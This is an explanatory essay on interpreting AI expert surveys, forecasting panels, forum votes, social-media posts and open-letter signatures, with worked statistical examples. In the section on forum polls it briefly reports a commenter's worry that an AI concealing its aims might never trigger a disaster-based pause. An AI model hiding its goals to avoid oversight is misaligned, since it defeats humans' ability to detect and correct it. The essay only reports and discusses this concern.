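| Survey | When people answered | A later appearance | Age of the answers by then |
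|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | November 2012 to mid-2013 | Posted on arXiv, August 2025 | About 12 years |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | Nolan's article, September 2026 | 4 years |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Journal version, October 2025 | 2 years |
| UCL | June–July 2024 | Tech Brew's report, April 2025 | 9 months |
| UCL | June–July 2024 | O'Donovan and colleagues' paper, 2026 | At least 17 months |

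The harm done by citing an older survey depends on the question. Nolan named the year of the survey, and the medians she quoted (5%, or 10% for losing control of AI) were the same in 2023. If she had quoted the HLMI date, it would have differed from the 2023 figure by 13 years.

Müller and Bostrom's survey could mislead people more seriously. A reader who finds the 2025 posting may think 2040 is a current forecast and conclude that researchers have recently moved their dates seven years earlier. The answers are a decade older than ESPAI's and concern an easier target. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, whereas ESPAI required machines to beat people at every task.

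The simplest way to keep a headline claim accurate is to include the date of the answers. "In October 2023, AI authors gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047" will still be true in 2030, but "AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047" may already be false.

### More recent readings

AI Impacts sent out another ESPAI in 2024. As of January 2026, its blog had no results from that wave, and its two newest survey posts were the reanalysis of the 2023 answers and the October 2025 *FAQ* on methods. The most widely quoted survey of AI researchers therefore still reflected opinions from before most of today's AI systems existed.

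The survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 is more recent and found a majority for slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but readers would need a lot of supporting detail to rely on it. "Slowing or stopping" combines two positions. If 45% chose slowing and 7% chose stopping, the researchers mostly want a more careful version of the present course, whereas the reverse split would mean they mostly want to end it.

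A bare majority is also very sensitive to who took part. If the figure was 52% and people who favour slowing or stopping were only 1.1 times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be just under 50%. If they were twice as likely, it would be 35%. The report is a good reason to look up the survey, but it is a poor basis for saying what most AI researchers want until someone can check who was invited, how many answered and what options they saw.

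LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, surveys experts much more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, with a group of superforecasters answering the same questions. Members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their forecasts. The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and people from industry, so LEAP's "median expert" isn't the median practitioner.

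In April and May 2026, members forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The definition required a commercial system that outperforms a very good professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median expert forecast of 2050, while superforecasters predicted 2047.

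The 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree on AGI before 2100. Experts estimated the probability of that agreement before giving their dates, and the median was 80%. Someone who held the median view on both questions would see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The median expert also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same assumption, which becomes 60% without it. The unconditional 50% date would therefore fall in about 2057 or 2058.

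In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, members predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these averages compare the same people, a change in who took part can't explain the increases.

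The average rose only slightly, but about 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. Two surveys of different people could have produced the same averages without showing that anyone had become less impressed by AI.

Panels have weaknesses too. Members who drop out may differ from those who stay, and people who spend most of an hour every month thinking about AI's future may come to think differently from colleagues who don't. LEAP can check for this by comparing long-standing members with new recruits answering the same question for the first time.

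### Forecasts that depend on a scenario

In May and June 2026, LEAP's experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. They gave separate answers for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and a world where it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. These are the medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

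| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's headline was a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold because the risk in the slow scenario is so small by then.

A reader who wants one overall number has to decide how likely each scenario is. The 23% that experts gave for rapid progress is the share of the panel they expected to choose that scenario, not the probability that it will happen. News coverage has nonetheless reported it as a probability. Aigazine, for example, wrote that experts were putting 23% odds on rapid progress. Without reliable probabilities for the scenarios, the table supports only a range. If the risk under moderate progress is between the risks in the other two scenarios, someone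 who holds the median views would put the overall chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 between 2% and 10%.

That range includes ESPAI's 5%, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. LEAP's outcome could leave nine-tenths of humanity alive, so it should be more likely than extinction. Many of LEAP's experts also don't work on AI.

The same experts also expected large benefits. In the next wave, in June and July 2026, the median expert forecast a US life expectancy of 95 years in 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The experts did not expect people to be much more satisfied with their lives in either case. Each wave covers a different theme, so quoting only one wave can easily make the panel look gloomier or more cheerful than it is.

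### How forecasts have fared

AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, surveyed 421 people at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025 about how they expected AI to progress during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
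| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

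The forecasters did well on test scores, considering that the best FrontierMath score was 2% when the survey opened. They did worse on effects outside the laboratory, expecting about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern.

They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Such forecasts can be scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. These three score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But three questions are far too few to judge a forecaster, and events given a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten.

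AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, so its respondents resemble neither LEAP's panel nor the researchers ESPAI surveyed. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, while 38% of ESPAI respondents gave at least 10%. The AI Digest group forecast test scores well, but those who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast 2025 no better than those who expected it later. This suggests that a year of test scores can't do much to settle disputes about the longer term, including the risk of catastrophe.

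LEAP's experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. In an earlier wave, the median expert forecast that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one recent set of the problems soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

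Something similar happened in spring 2026. The research organisation METR estimates the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

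ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, including building a payment processing site from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help. AI agents can now do both. RE-Bench includes fine-tuning a small language model, and by the end of 2025 the best AI system had passed the human experts' average on most of the benchmark's problems. ESPAI's standard was also fairly easy to meet, since it counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year of trying.

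Reaching these milestones two years early doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance by 2028 expects it to happen before then half the time. A fairer test would check whether AI achieves about half of the survey's 39 tasks before their 50% dates. Even that test would be limited, because the same advances in language models have made many of the tasks possible. If AI achieves 30 of them early, researchers may have made one large mistake about language models rather than 30 separate ones.

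### When a wrong forecast points to a bad measurement

If LEAP's experts sincerely expected programming scores to rise slowly, the survey measured their beliefs correctly, even though those beliefs were wrong. A minister who had relied on the panel to learn what AI would soon be able to do would be right to suspect that its other short-term forecasts also underestimate the speed of progress. The AI Digest respondents forecast test scores well, but that doesn't make them representative of practitioners.

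Some errors, however, suggest that a survey failed to record what people thought. A few respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.8. Epoch AI suspects they hadn't considered the limit, although the survey mentioned it. Their answers probably reflect a general sense that AI will improve quickly, more than any belief about the benchmark.

The revenue question shows how to tell the two kinds of error apart. Respondents may have confused annualised revenue (the current rate of income scaled to a full year) with the total for 2025, which would be lower. The survey also gave them a partly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Either problem could have led people who expected rapid growth to give a low forecast.

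Epoch AI read the 33 explanations respondents wrote. Nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two referred to the full-year total, and the other 22 were too vague to classify, so confusion over the term was probably not the main cause of the error. Many respondents had assumed that revenue would double or triple. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. The outdated starting figure therefore explains a few billion dollars of the error, and most of the rest came from respondents expecting revenue to grow more slowly than it did.

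Nobody could have separated the two without the written explanations. A survey too short to ask for explanations can at least record when each person answered. Comparing the METR forecasts that LEAP members made before 8 May with those made afterwards would show how much of the panel's caution disappeared once members could see the new result.

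## Reading votes and comments on forums

Large surveys of AI researchers come out every year or two, but people argue about AI on forums every day and often explain their reasons. Anyone can read the arguments and see how many votes they got. But nobody invited the voters, so there is no sampling frame or response rate, and a vote isn't an answer to any particular question.

### Who uses the forums

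LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning, founded in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. According to its FAQ, his writing attracted many people interested in AI safety. The site's unofficial 2024 census had 279 respondents. Of the 267 who named a field, 41 (15%) worked or studied in AI and 98 (37%) in practical computing, such as programming. Sixty-two respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, more than the number who worked or studied in AI.

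The 15% is a rough guide, because anyone who saw the census could take it. About 27% of respondents had written a post that reached the front page, and the organiser didn't believe this was true of users in general. More than 30,000 people subscribe to the site's emails of selected posts, so the census reached a very small part of the site's audience.

The same team runs the AI Alignment Forum, which is meant for AI safety researchers. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, with a second score that counts only votes from people with voting rights on the Alignment Forum. This score probably comes closest to recording practitioners' votes, but it covers only practitioners who work on safety.

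The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey* (Sarah, 2024) reports 609 valid responses. About 13,700 people logged in during the year before the survey, and the forum's team estimated the total number of users at 20,000 to 30,000. People must log in to vote, so between a third and a half of users could not have voted that year. The write-up's text doesn't give the number of users who work in AI.

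Hacker News is a link-sharing site popular with programmers, and r/MachineLearning is Reddit's forum for machine learning. Both allow pseudonyms, so their vote totals don't show how many voters work in AI.

### How a score arises

A karma score on LessWrong or the EA Forum is a total of weighted votes, so it doesn't show how many people voted. LessWrong's *Vote Strength* and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* list the same weights, which depend on the voter's own karma. A normal vote takes one click, and a strong vote takes a longer press.

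| Voter's karma | Points from a normal vote | Points from a strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A few heavy votes can therefore outweigh many light ones. These three invented comments all have a score of 12:

| Votes for | Votes against | Score | Voters in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 normal votes from new users | 6 normal votes from new users | 18 − 6 = 12 | 75% |
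| 2 strong votes, from users with 10,000 and 100 karma | None | 9 + 3 = 12 | 100% |
| 4 strong votes from users with 5,000 karma | 20 normal votes from new users | 32 − 20 = 12 | 17% |

LessWrong shows the number of votes when a reader hovers over the score. The count would show that only two people voted on the second comment, but it wouldn't help distinguish the first from the third, because both have 24 votes.

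Users also decide how often to vote strongly. A user with 1,000 karma who always votes strongly has three times the influence of one with the same karma who never does. One LessWrong user who checked six weeks of their own votes found that they had strong-voted on at most 2% of comments, but said they often did so during community controversies. Scores may therefore differ most from a headcount on the most divisive issues.

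Henry, an EA Forum user, started a debate about whether giving more voting power to users with more karma encourages groupthink. Defenders replied that the system keeps moderation manageable and that the users with the most karma disagree with one another. LessWrong adopted it partly to stop waves of new users from swamping the site. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that the users with the most karma tend to be the most active and committed, and so are already more likely to share the group's beliefs. Both sides could be right, because weighted votes may make a forum better to read, but they also make karma a measure of what established members want to see.

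Karma is also very unevenly distributed. Among the 207 people who reported their karma in the 2024 LessWrong census, the mean was 1,161 and the median was 89. The published ranges imply that the 32 people with more than 1,000 karma held at least 72% of the group's total. Voting power is less concentrated because vote weights rise slowly with karma. *EA EDA* lists the most active EA Forum users of 2023. Six of the ten most frequent commenters were also among the ten users who earned the most karma. Four of the ten most frequent posters were organisations, including the Center for AI Safety.

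### How early votes lead to more votes

Posts with more votes rank higher, so more people see them and can vote on them. Hacker News divides a story's points by a power of the time since someone submitted it. If that power were 2, a story with 25 points after five hours would rank the same as one with 100 points after ten. User flags, software and moderators also affect the order. LessWrong has used the same basic formula for its front page.

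Luck in the first hour can therefore matter a lot. Someone submitted the same story to Hacker News three times within two days. The first two submissions got 6 upvotes in total, and the third got 437. The difference can't be due to what readers thought of the story.

Comment scores have a similar problem. *About ranking* (2020), written for the forum software Lemmy, criticises Reddit for giving early comments an overwhelming advantage over later ones. A good reply posted on the second day may score only 3 because few people scrolled far enough to see it.

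Downvotes can also hide a comment before most readers have seen it. One participant in Henry's debate gave the example of a comment with three strong downvotes, worth 9, 8 and 7 points, and nine normal upvotes, worth 2 each. Its score is −6 even though three-quarters of the voters upvoted it. Hacker News has no downvotes on stories, so readers can't tell from a story's score how many people objected to it.

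### Approval and agreement

LessWrong asks people to upvote what they want to see more of. The EA Forum's guidelines say that a strong upvote should not mean "I agree and want others to see this opinion first." People who follow these rules will sometimes upvote an argument they think is wrong.

LessWrong added a second vote on comments so that readers could register agreement or disagreement separately from karma, and the EA Forum copied it. On the EA Forum, agreement votes don't change anyone's karma or the order of comments. Agreement votes are much better evidence of opinion than karma, but people can cast them as strong votes too, so the total isn't a headcount. Readers also get only one agreement vote per comment, even if they accept only some of its claims.

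Besides agreement, a high karma score can reflect several things:

- **Usefulness or novelty.** The EA Forum suggests a strong upvote when a reader has learned something important.
- **The author's standing.** One forum user admitted to strong-voting to support a person or an opinion strategically. Authors' own votes count too, because LessWrong gives each new post a strong upvote from its author by default. A post by someone with 10,000 karma starts at 9.
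- **Amusement or custom.** According to *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), people who comment that they took the survey traditionally get upvotes for it. Some of those comments consist of the word "done".
- **A subject that everyone can discuss.** *Forum karma overrates some posts* concerns a dispute over whether community news gets more karma than it deserves because so many people have something to say about it.
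- **A view of what the score should be.** A rough guess based on interviews with LessWrong users is that 30% to 60% of them have some idea of how much karma a post ought to have. If they like a post but think its score is already high enough, they may not vote.

Reddit makes it easier to separate attention from approval, because it publishes the share of votes that are upvotes. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) used this share in a study of Reddit posts about data centres. Posts opposing them drew 43,946 comments and posts favouring them drew 5,154, a ratio of 8.5 to 1. Much of that gap arose because there were more opposing posts, and the ratio per post was about 3.4 to 1. The opposing posts also had significantly higher scores, but their share of upvotes didn't differ significantly from that of the favourable posts. The higher scores therefore seem to come from more people voting rather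 than from readers liking the posts more.

### From a pile of comments to a finding

An analyst who wants to know whether LessWrong commenters favour pausing AI development should define the set of posts before reading any, for example every post from 2026 that contains certain words. Otherwise they will tend to choose the threads they remember, which are often the angriest. They should also keep the posts that take no side. In the data centre study, 246 of 798 posts were against, 96 were in favour and 456 took no stance. Opposing posts made up 31% of the total, but they would have made up 72% if the neutral posts had been left out.

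The next task is to classify each comment's stance, meaning its position on a particular proposal. Sentiment usually means how positive or negative the language sounds. "I'd be delighted if they shut it all down" sounds cheerful but supports a halt. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Opus recovered human stance labels far better when the prompt asked for stance than when it asked for sentiment. Sentiment results therefore call for caution when used to infer opinions. In *Analyzing User Perceptions of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Reddit* (2025), a program that scores the tone of words rated 54% of 10,733 entries as positive, which doesn't show that 54% of the writers approve of chatbots.

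The proposal also has to be specific. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of spoken arguments about AI, classified one statement as optimistic about extinction risk but pessimistic about the reliability of AI systems. A single label for "attitude to AI risk" would have captured only half of that view.

People should then check a sample of the machine's labels, because even a fairly accurate classifier can badly distort a small share. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments really support a pause. If the classifier finds 90% of them but also mislabels 10% of the other 900, it will report 180 supporters, or 18% instead of 10%. An analyst who knows both error rates can undo the damage:

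true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 10%. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit reactions to new AI models, tested its classifier on 150 hand-labelled posts. The researchers had picked 50 posts from each category that an earlier version of the classifier predicted, to ensure enough examples of rare views. The sample therefore has a different mix of views from the forum, and the analyst has to allow for that when estimating forum-wide error rates.

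Some comments don't come from people. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of how Reddit users respond to legal advice from AI, began with 5,341 reactions and kept the 4,993 that a language model classed as human. The researchers then labelled stance by keywords and with a language model, and treated the model's labels as an aid to interpretation, not as the truth. If the two methods give very different totals, the labels aren't reliable enough for a headline figure.

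Authors and voters need separate analyses. If 70% of posts favour a pause, that figure describes the people who chose to write posts, and their readers may disagree. Weighting each post's stance by its karma does not measure public opinion either, because one reader may have voted on thirty of the posts.

Finally, the analyst should count people as well as comments. Suppose a thread has 60 comments in favour of a pause and 40 against. If five enthusiasts wrote 50 of the favourable comments and everyone else commented once, only 15 of the 55 participants (27%) were in favour. A single community can skew a sample in the same way. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) analysed 63 posts from pro-AI communities for stance, but 61 of them came from one subreddit, r/DefendingAIArt, so they are weak evidence about pro-AI communities in general.

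Most of these studies examine how Reddit users react to AI products, data centres and similar topics, and none was designed to measure what practitioners believe. There appears to be little comparable research on the views of LessWrong or EA Forum users, so claims about what they think usually rest on someone's impression or an informal poll.

### A poll on slowing AI down

In or before August 2025, a LessWrong user posted *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* to settle a dispute about the site's community, whose members often call themselves rationalists. Some critics said rationalists wanted to speed AI up, and others said they wanted to stop it altogether. The user posted each of about two dozen policies as a separate comment, from never building AGI to subsidising superintelligence everywhere, and asked people to cast only agreement votes.

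About 30 people had voted after three days. Pausing AI now, if the whole world did so, had the strongest support. Making progress very slow, pausing after a major disaster, and pausing if AI began greatly accelerating its own development also did well. Never building AGI met strong opposition. The author concluded that rationalists seem to prefer a global pause now or soon, but warned that the selection bias could be large.

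The votes give a rough ranking of the policies among those who voted, but not the percentage who favour each one, because some votes count more than others. People could also support as many policies as they liked, and the author thought they were agreeing with any policy they considered good, even if they didn't think it was enough. Someone who wants AGI never to be built might also have supported a temporary pause.

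The results near zero are the hardest to interpret. The author reported near-zero support for a pause by one country acting alone. If that means a net score near zero, voters may have been sharply divided, with ten agreeing and ten disagreeing, for example, or hardly anyone may have been interested enough to vote. Readers would need the number of votes on each side to know which happened.

The conclusion about rationalists is too strong for a poll of 30 volunteers. Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and here people chose whether to vote, so Meng's identity applies as it does to ESPAI. The poll shows that some rationalists want a pause, but not how common that wish is. It also can't show what AI practitioners want, because it had no question about jobs.

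A similar poll on the EA Forum had a better design. Each person placed themselves at one point on a scale, and 39 did so:

| Position | Share of 39 votes |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% |
| Other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate AI in a safe US lab | 5% |

Each person counts once, so these figures are shares of the voters. 59% wanted AI stopped or paused, either now or under some condition. But the sample was small and self-selected. EA Forum polls also show each voter's avatar on the scale, so some people may have avoided an unpopular position or not voted at all.

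The people who run a forum could measure its users' beliefs much better with little extra effort. They could message a random sample of accounts that had logged in during the past month, ask each person's occupation, and keep the answers private. If they invited 500 people and 250 replied, they could report a 50% response rate and compare AI practitioners with other respondents. The results would still describe only the forum's users, but readers would know what kinds of work those users did.

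### What forums record well

Forum posts have dates, so they can show that an argument was in circulation by a certain time. The argument may be older than the earliest post, since people may have discussed it privately for years. Links show some of the ways it spread. The page for the LessWrong poll, for example, lists later comments that linked to it between August and October 2025, including one on the EA Forum. Karma matters less for tracing an argument's history, because a post with a score of 4 can still be the first to make the argument.

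Forums also preserve people's reasons in their own words. In the LessWrong poll, one option was to pause AI if it caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. A commenter asked what would happen if no such disaster were publicly visible, because an AI that concealed its aims might never trigger the pause. A survey would have recorded whether that person supported the policy, but not the objection. Like interviews, though, such comments don't show how common each argument is.

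Counting posts by subject shows what a community pays attention to, which can differ greatly from what its members believe. One EA Forum user estimated that about half of the top posts were about AI. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 31% chose AI risk as their top cause, while between 86% and 96% were concerned about it. The two survey figures differ because respondents named their top concern in one case and rated their concern in the other. The UCL survey and ESPAI differ in the same way.

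Forums are also a cheap place to test survey questions. After the EA Forum poll, its organiser noticed that it should have included the option of pausing once AI reaches AGI. Another of the organiser's polls asked what counts as "doom", and about 80% of the 21 respondents didn't include a future in which humanity survives but loses control of its future. A survey team can't tell from 21 answers how most people use the word, but it can see that the word is ambiguous.

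## Reading posts, resignations and open letters

Readers can usually find out where someone who resigns in public or signs an open letter works, which they can rarely do for someone who votes on a forum. Many of these people are current or former staff of the leading AI companies, a group that surveys of paper authors mostly miss. In 2026, a joint statement signed by more than a thousand employees in July and a resignation from Anthropic in September brought their views to a wide audience.

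### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself. Later in the thread, he added that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people who sound measured in the press express fear to him. The next evening he explained his worries to Anderson Cooper on CNN.

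Axios's figure of over 110 million views is for the post that opened the thread. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), an article that reproduced posts by Coxon and others who agreed with him, shows 24.1 million for the later post about what AI builders believe. The figures are for different posts at different times, and adding them would count many readers twice. X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether or not they read it, and the same person can be counted more than once.

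The posts that Zeteo reproduced also show how poorly views track approval:

| Author of the post | Views | Likes | Likes per 1,000 views | Replies per 100 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon (later post in the thread) | 24.1 million | 119,000 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | 40.2 million | 57,100 | 1.4 | 8.2 |
| Anna Wang, Anthropic | 2.0 million | 22,200 | 11.0 | 3.8 |
| Drake Thomas, Anthropic | 1.0 million | 4,820 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
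| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | 506,000 | 1,490 | 2.9 | 5.5 |

Hubinger's post had 20 times as many views as Wang's but only an eighth as many likes per view. It also had the most replies per like. The most likely reason is that it spread far beyond people who sympathised with it, since Axios reported that many saw it as a communications blunder or fear marketing. Ranking these posts by views would put the most disputed one first.

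### What the named researchers said

Several well-known people gave figures that month or had earlier ones quoted again. Zeteo, Axios and The Jerusalem Post reported most of these figures. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, a longstanding AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week.

| Person | Chance | Outcome | Deadline |
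|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | None reported |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | None reported |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | "Meaningful risk" | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Very near term |
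| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | Doesn't know | Literal extinction | None |

These figures measure different things. Amodei's 25% includes outcomes that people could survive, so it may imply a lower chance of extinction than Hinton's 10%. The time frame matters just as much. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years would become 65% within a century. Hubinger may well expect most of the danger to come early, so his long-run figure could be much lower than 65%. But two researchers who both say "10%" could still disagree several-fold about the total risk.

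Wolfe declined to give a number. He wrote that AI could go badly in several ways and that humanity would be lucky to avoid them all. Zeteo nevertheless included him among nine experts "warning it could kill us all very soon". A reader who saw only the headline would think he was forecasting imminent extinction, but he had expressed fear about the pace of AI and uncertainty about extinction.

The posts show that named people with senior technical jobs at leading companies, not only outsiders, say that AI could cause human extinction. Some put the chance at 10% or more. The view predates the posts. In 2023, at least 38% of ESPAI respondents gave outcomes as bad as extinction a chance of 10% or more, although none of the questions set a deadline as short as Hubinger's.

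It is much harder to tell how many of their colleagues agree. Wang wrote that Coxon's concern was "a common sentiment amongst my peers", and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Both know these companies from the inside, so their impressions are better evidence than an outsider's guess. But Turner's job was to think about how to prevent such a disaster, and the colleagues he knew best probably worked on the same problem. Peers who disagree may also avoid the subject.

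Some prominent researchers disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the idea of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S." Others share some of Coxon's concerns but disagree more mildly. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that he did not think the pace of AI development was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. Neither would fit on a list of experts predicting doom, and their views are unlikely to make headlines.

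### How a minority can dominate the feed

Researchers decide whether to post on X, and then other users' reposts and X's ranking software determine how many people see each post. Both stages can distort how common a belief appears to be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers are very worried about extinction. If 20 of those 100 post about it, and 18 of the other 900 post to disagree, 53% of the posts come from worried researchers. If each of those posts then gets ten times as many views as each post from a sceptical researcher, the worried researchers' posts receive 92% of the views, even though only 10% of researchers are very worried.

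*Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) provides good evidence that emotional language spreads further. In more than 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, each additional word that carried both moral judgement and emotion went with about 20% more retweets. Coxon's charge that companies are "gambling with our lives" is closer to that kind of language than a statement that the risk is small and hard to estimate would be. The study concerns political messages, though, and can't show how much of Coxon's audience came from his wording.

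Reactions on social media can also differ from public opinion in ways that are hard to correct. *Twitter Reaction to Events Often at Odds with Overall Public Opinion* (Pew Research Center, 2013) compared reactions on Twitter with national polls for eight news events. Twitter reactions were more liberal than the polls on some events and more conservative on others, so an analyst couldn't subtract a fixed amount of bias, even for one platform over a single year. The bias probably varies for AI too, since news of a resignation draws different people into the discussion than news of a medical discovery.

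No published study appears to match what AI researchers post on X with what the same people say in private. A useful one would start with a list of people chosen before the event, such as the contributors credited in the companies' reports on new models. The team would look up each person's posts during a fixed period and label their stance, using the same checks that forum comments need. Most importantly, the team would keep people on the list even if they posted nothing.

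Suppose the list has 500 names, of whom 60 agree with Coxon in public, 20 disagree and 420 say nothing. The team could report that 12% of the list agreed publicly, 4% disagreed and 84% were silent. A journalist who found only the posts would report that 75% of researchers agreed. Privately asking a random sample of the 420 for their views would show whether silence mostly meant disagreement, caution or a lack of interest in posting.

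### Counting the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*

The share of a company's employees who signed an open letter can be estimated, because the companies' staff numbers are at least roughly known. A 28 July 2026 copy of the signatory list for *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Of these signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 worked elsewhere, including at Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon.

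Dividing the signatures by the number of staff gives the minimum share of each company's staff that supported the statement. Staff numbers for late July are hard to establish because both Anthropic and OpenAI were growing quickly. Palazzolo's organisation chart for The Information, *Anthropic* (2026), updated in May, put Anthropic at around 3,000 employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) took its figure for 30 September from the company's registration filing. Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026) carried a report that OpenAI had 4,500 staff in March and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. The figures for Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, come from their annual reports for 2024.

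| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 3,000 (May 2026) to 5,300 (September 2026) | 10% to 18% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 4,500 (March 2026) to 8,000 (planned for end of 2026) | 4% to 7% |
| Google | 191 | About 183,000 (Alphabet, end of 2024) | About 0.1% |
| Meta | 62 | About 74,000 (end of 2024) | About 0.1% |

Using the larger staff number is the cautious choice, and it gives a minimum of 10% at Anthropic and 4% at OpenAI. *Pacing the Frontier* kept gaining signatories. Its official page later showed 1,171, and Clark put the total at about 1,337 in *Import AI 467*. Even if all 203 additional signatories worked at Anthropic, its minimum would rise only to 14%.

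This is a lower bound because a missing signature can mean almost anything. If nobody signs a text they reject, then:

share who signed = share who accept the text × share of those people who signed it

At Anthropic, 10% of employees signed. This could mean that every employee accepted the text and one in ten signed, or that a fifth accepted it and half of those signed. We can't tell from the list which is closer, but we could find out by asking a random sample of non-signatories whether they accept the text. If 40% of them did, total support at Anthropic would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40, or 46%.

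The Google and Meta figures are nearly useless as a guide to what practitioners believe, because most employees of both companies do not build AI models, and many may never have heard of the letter. If 5,000 people at Google worked on such models, and all 191 signatories came from that group, the minimum level of support among them would be about 4%. Nobody can calculate the real minimum without knowing how many employees build these models.

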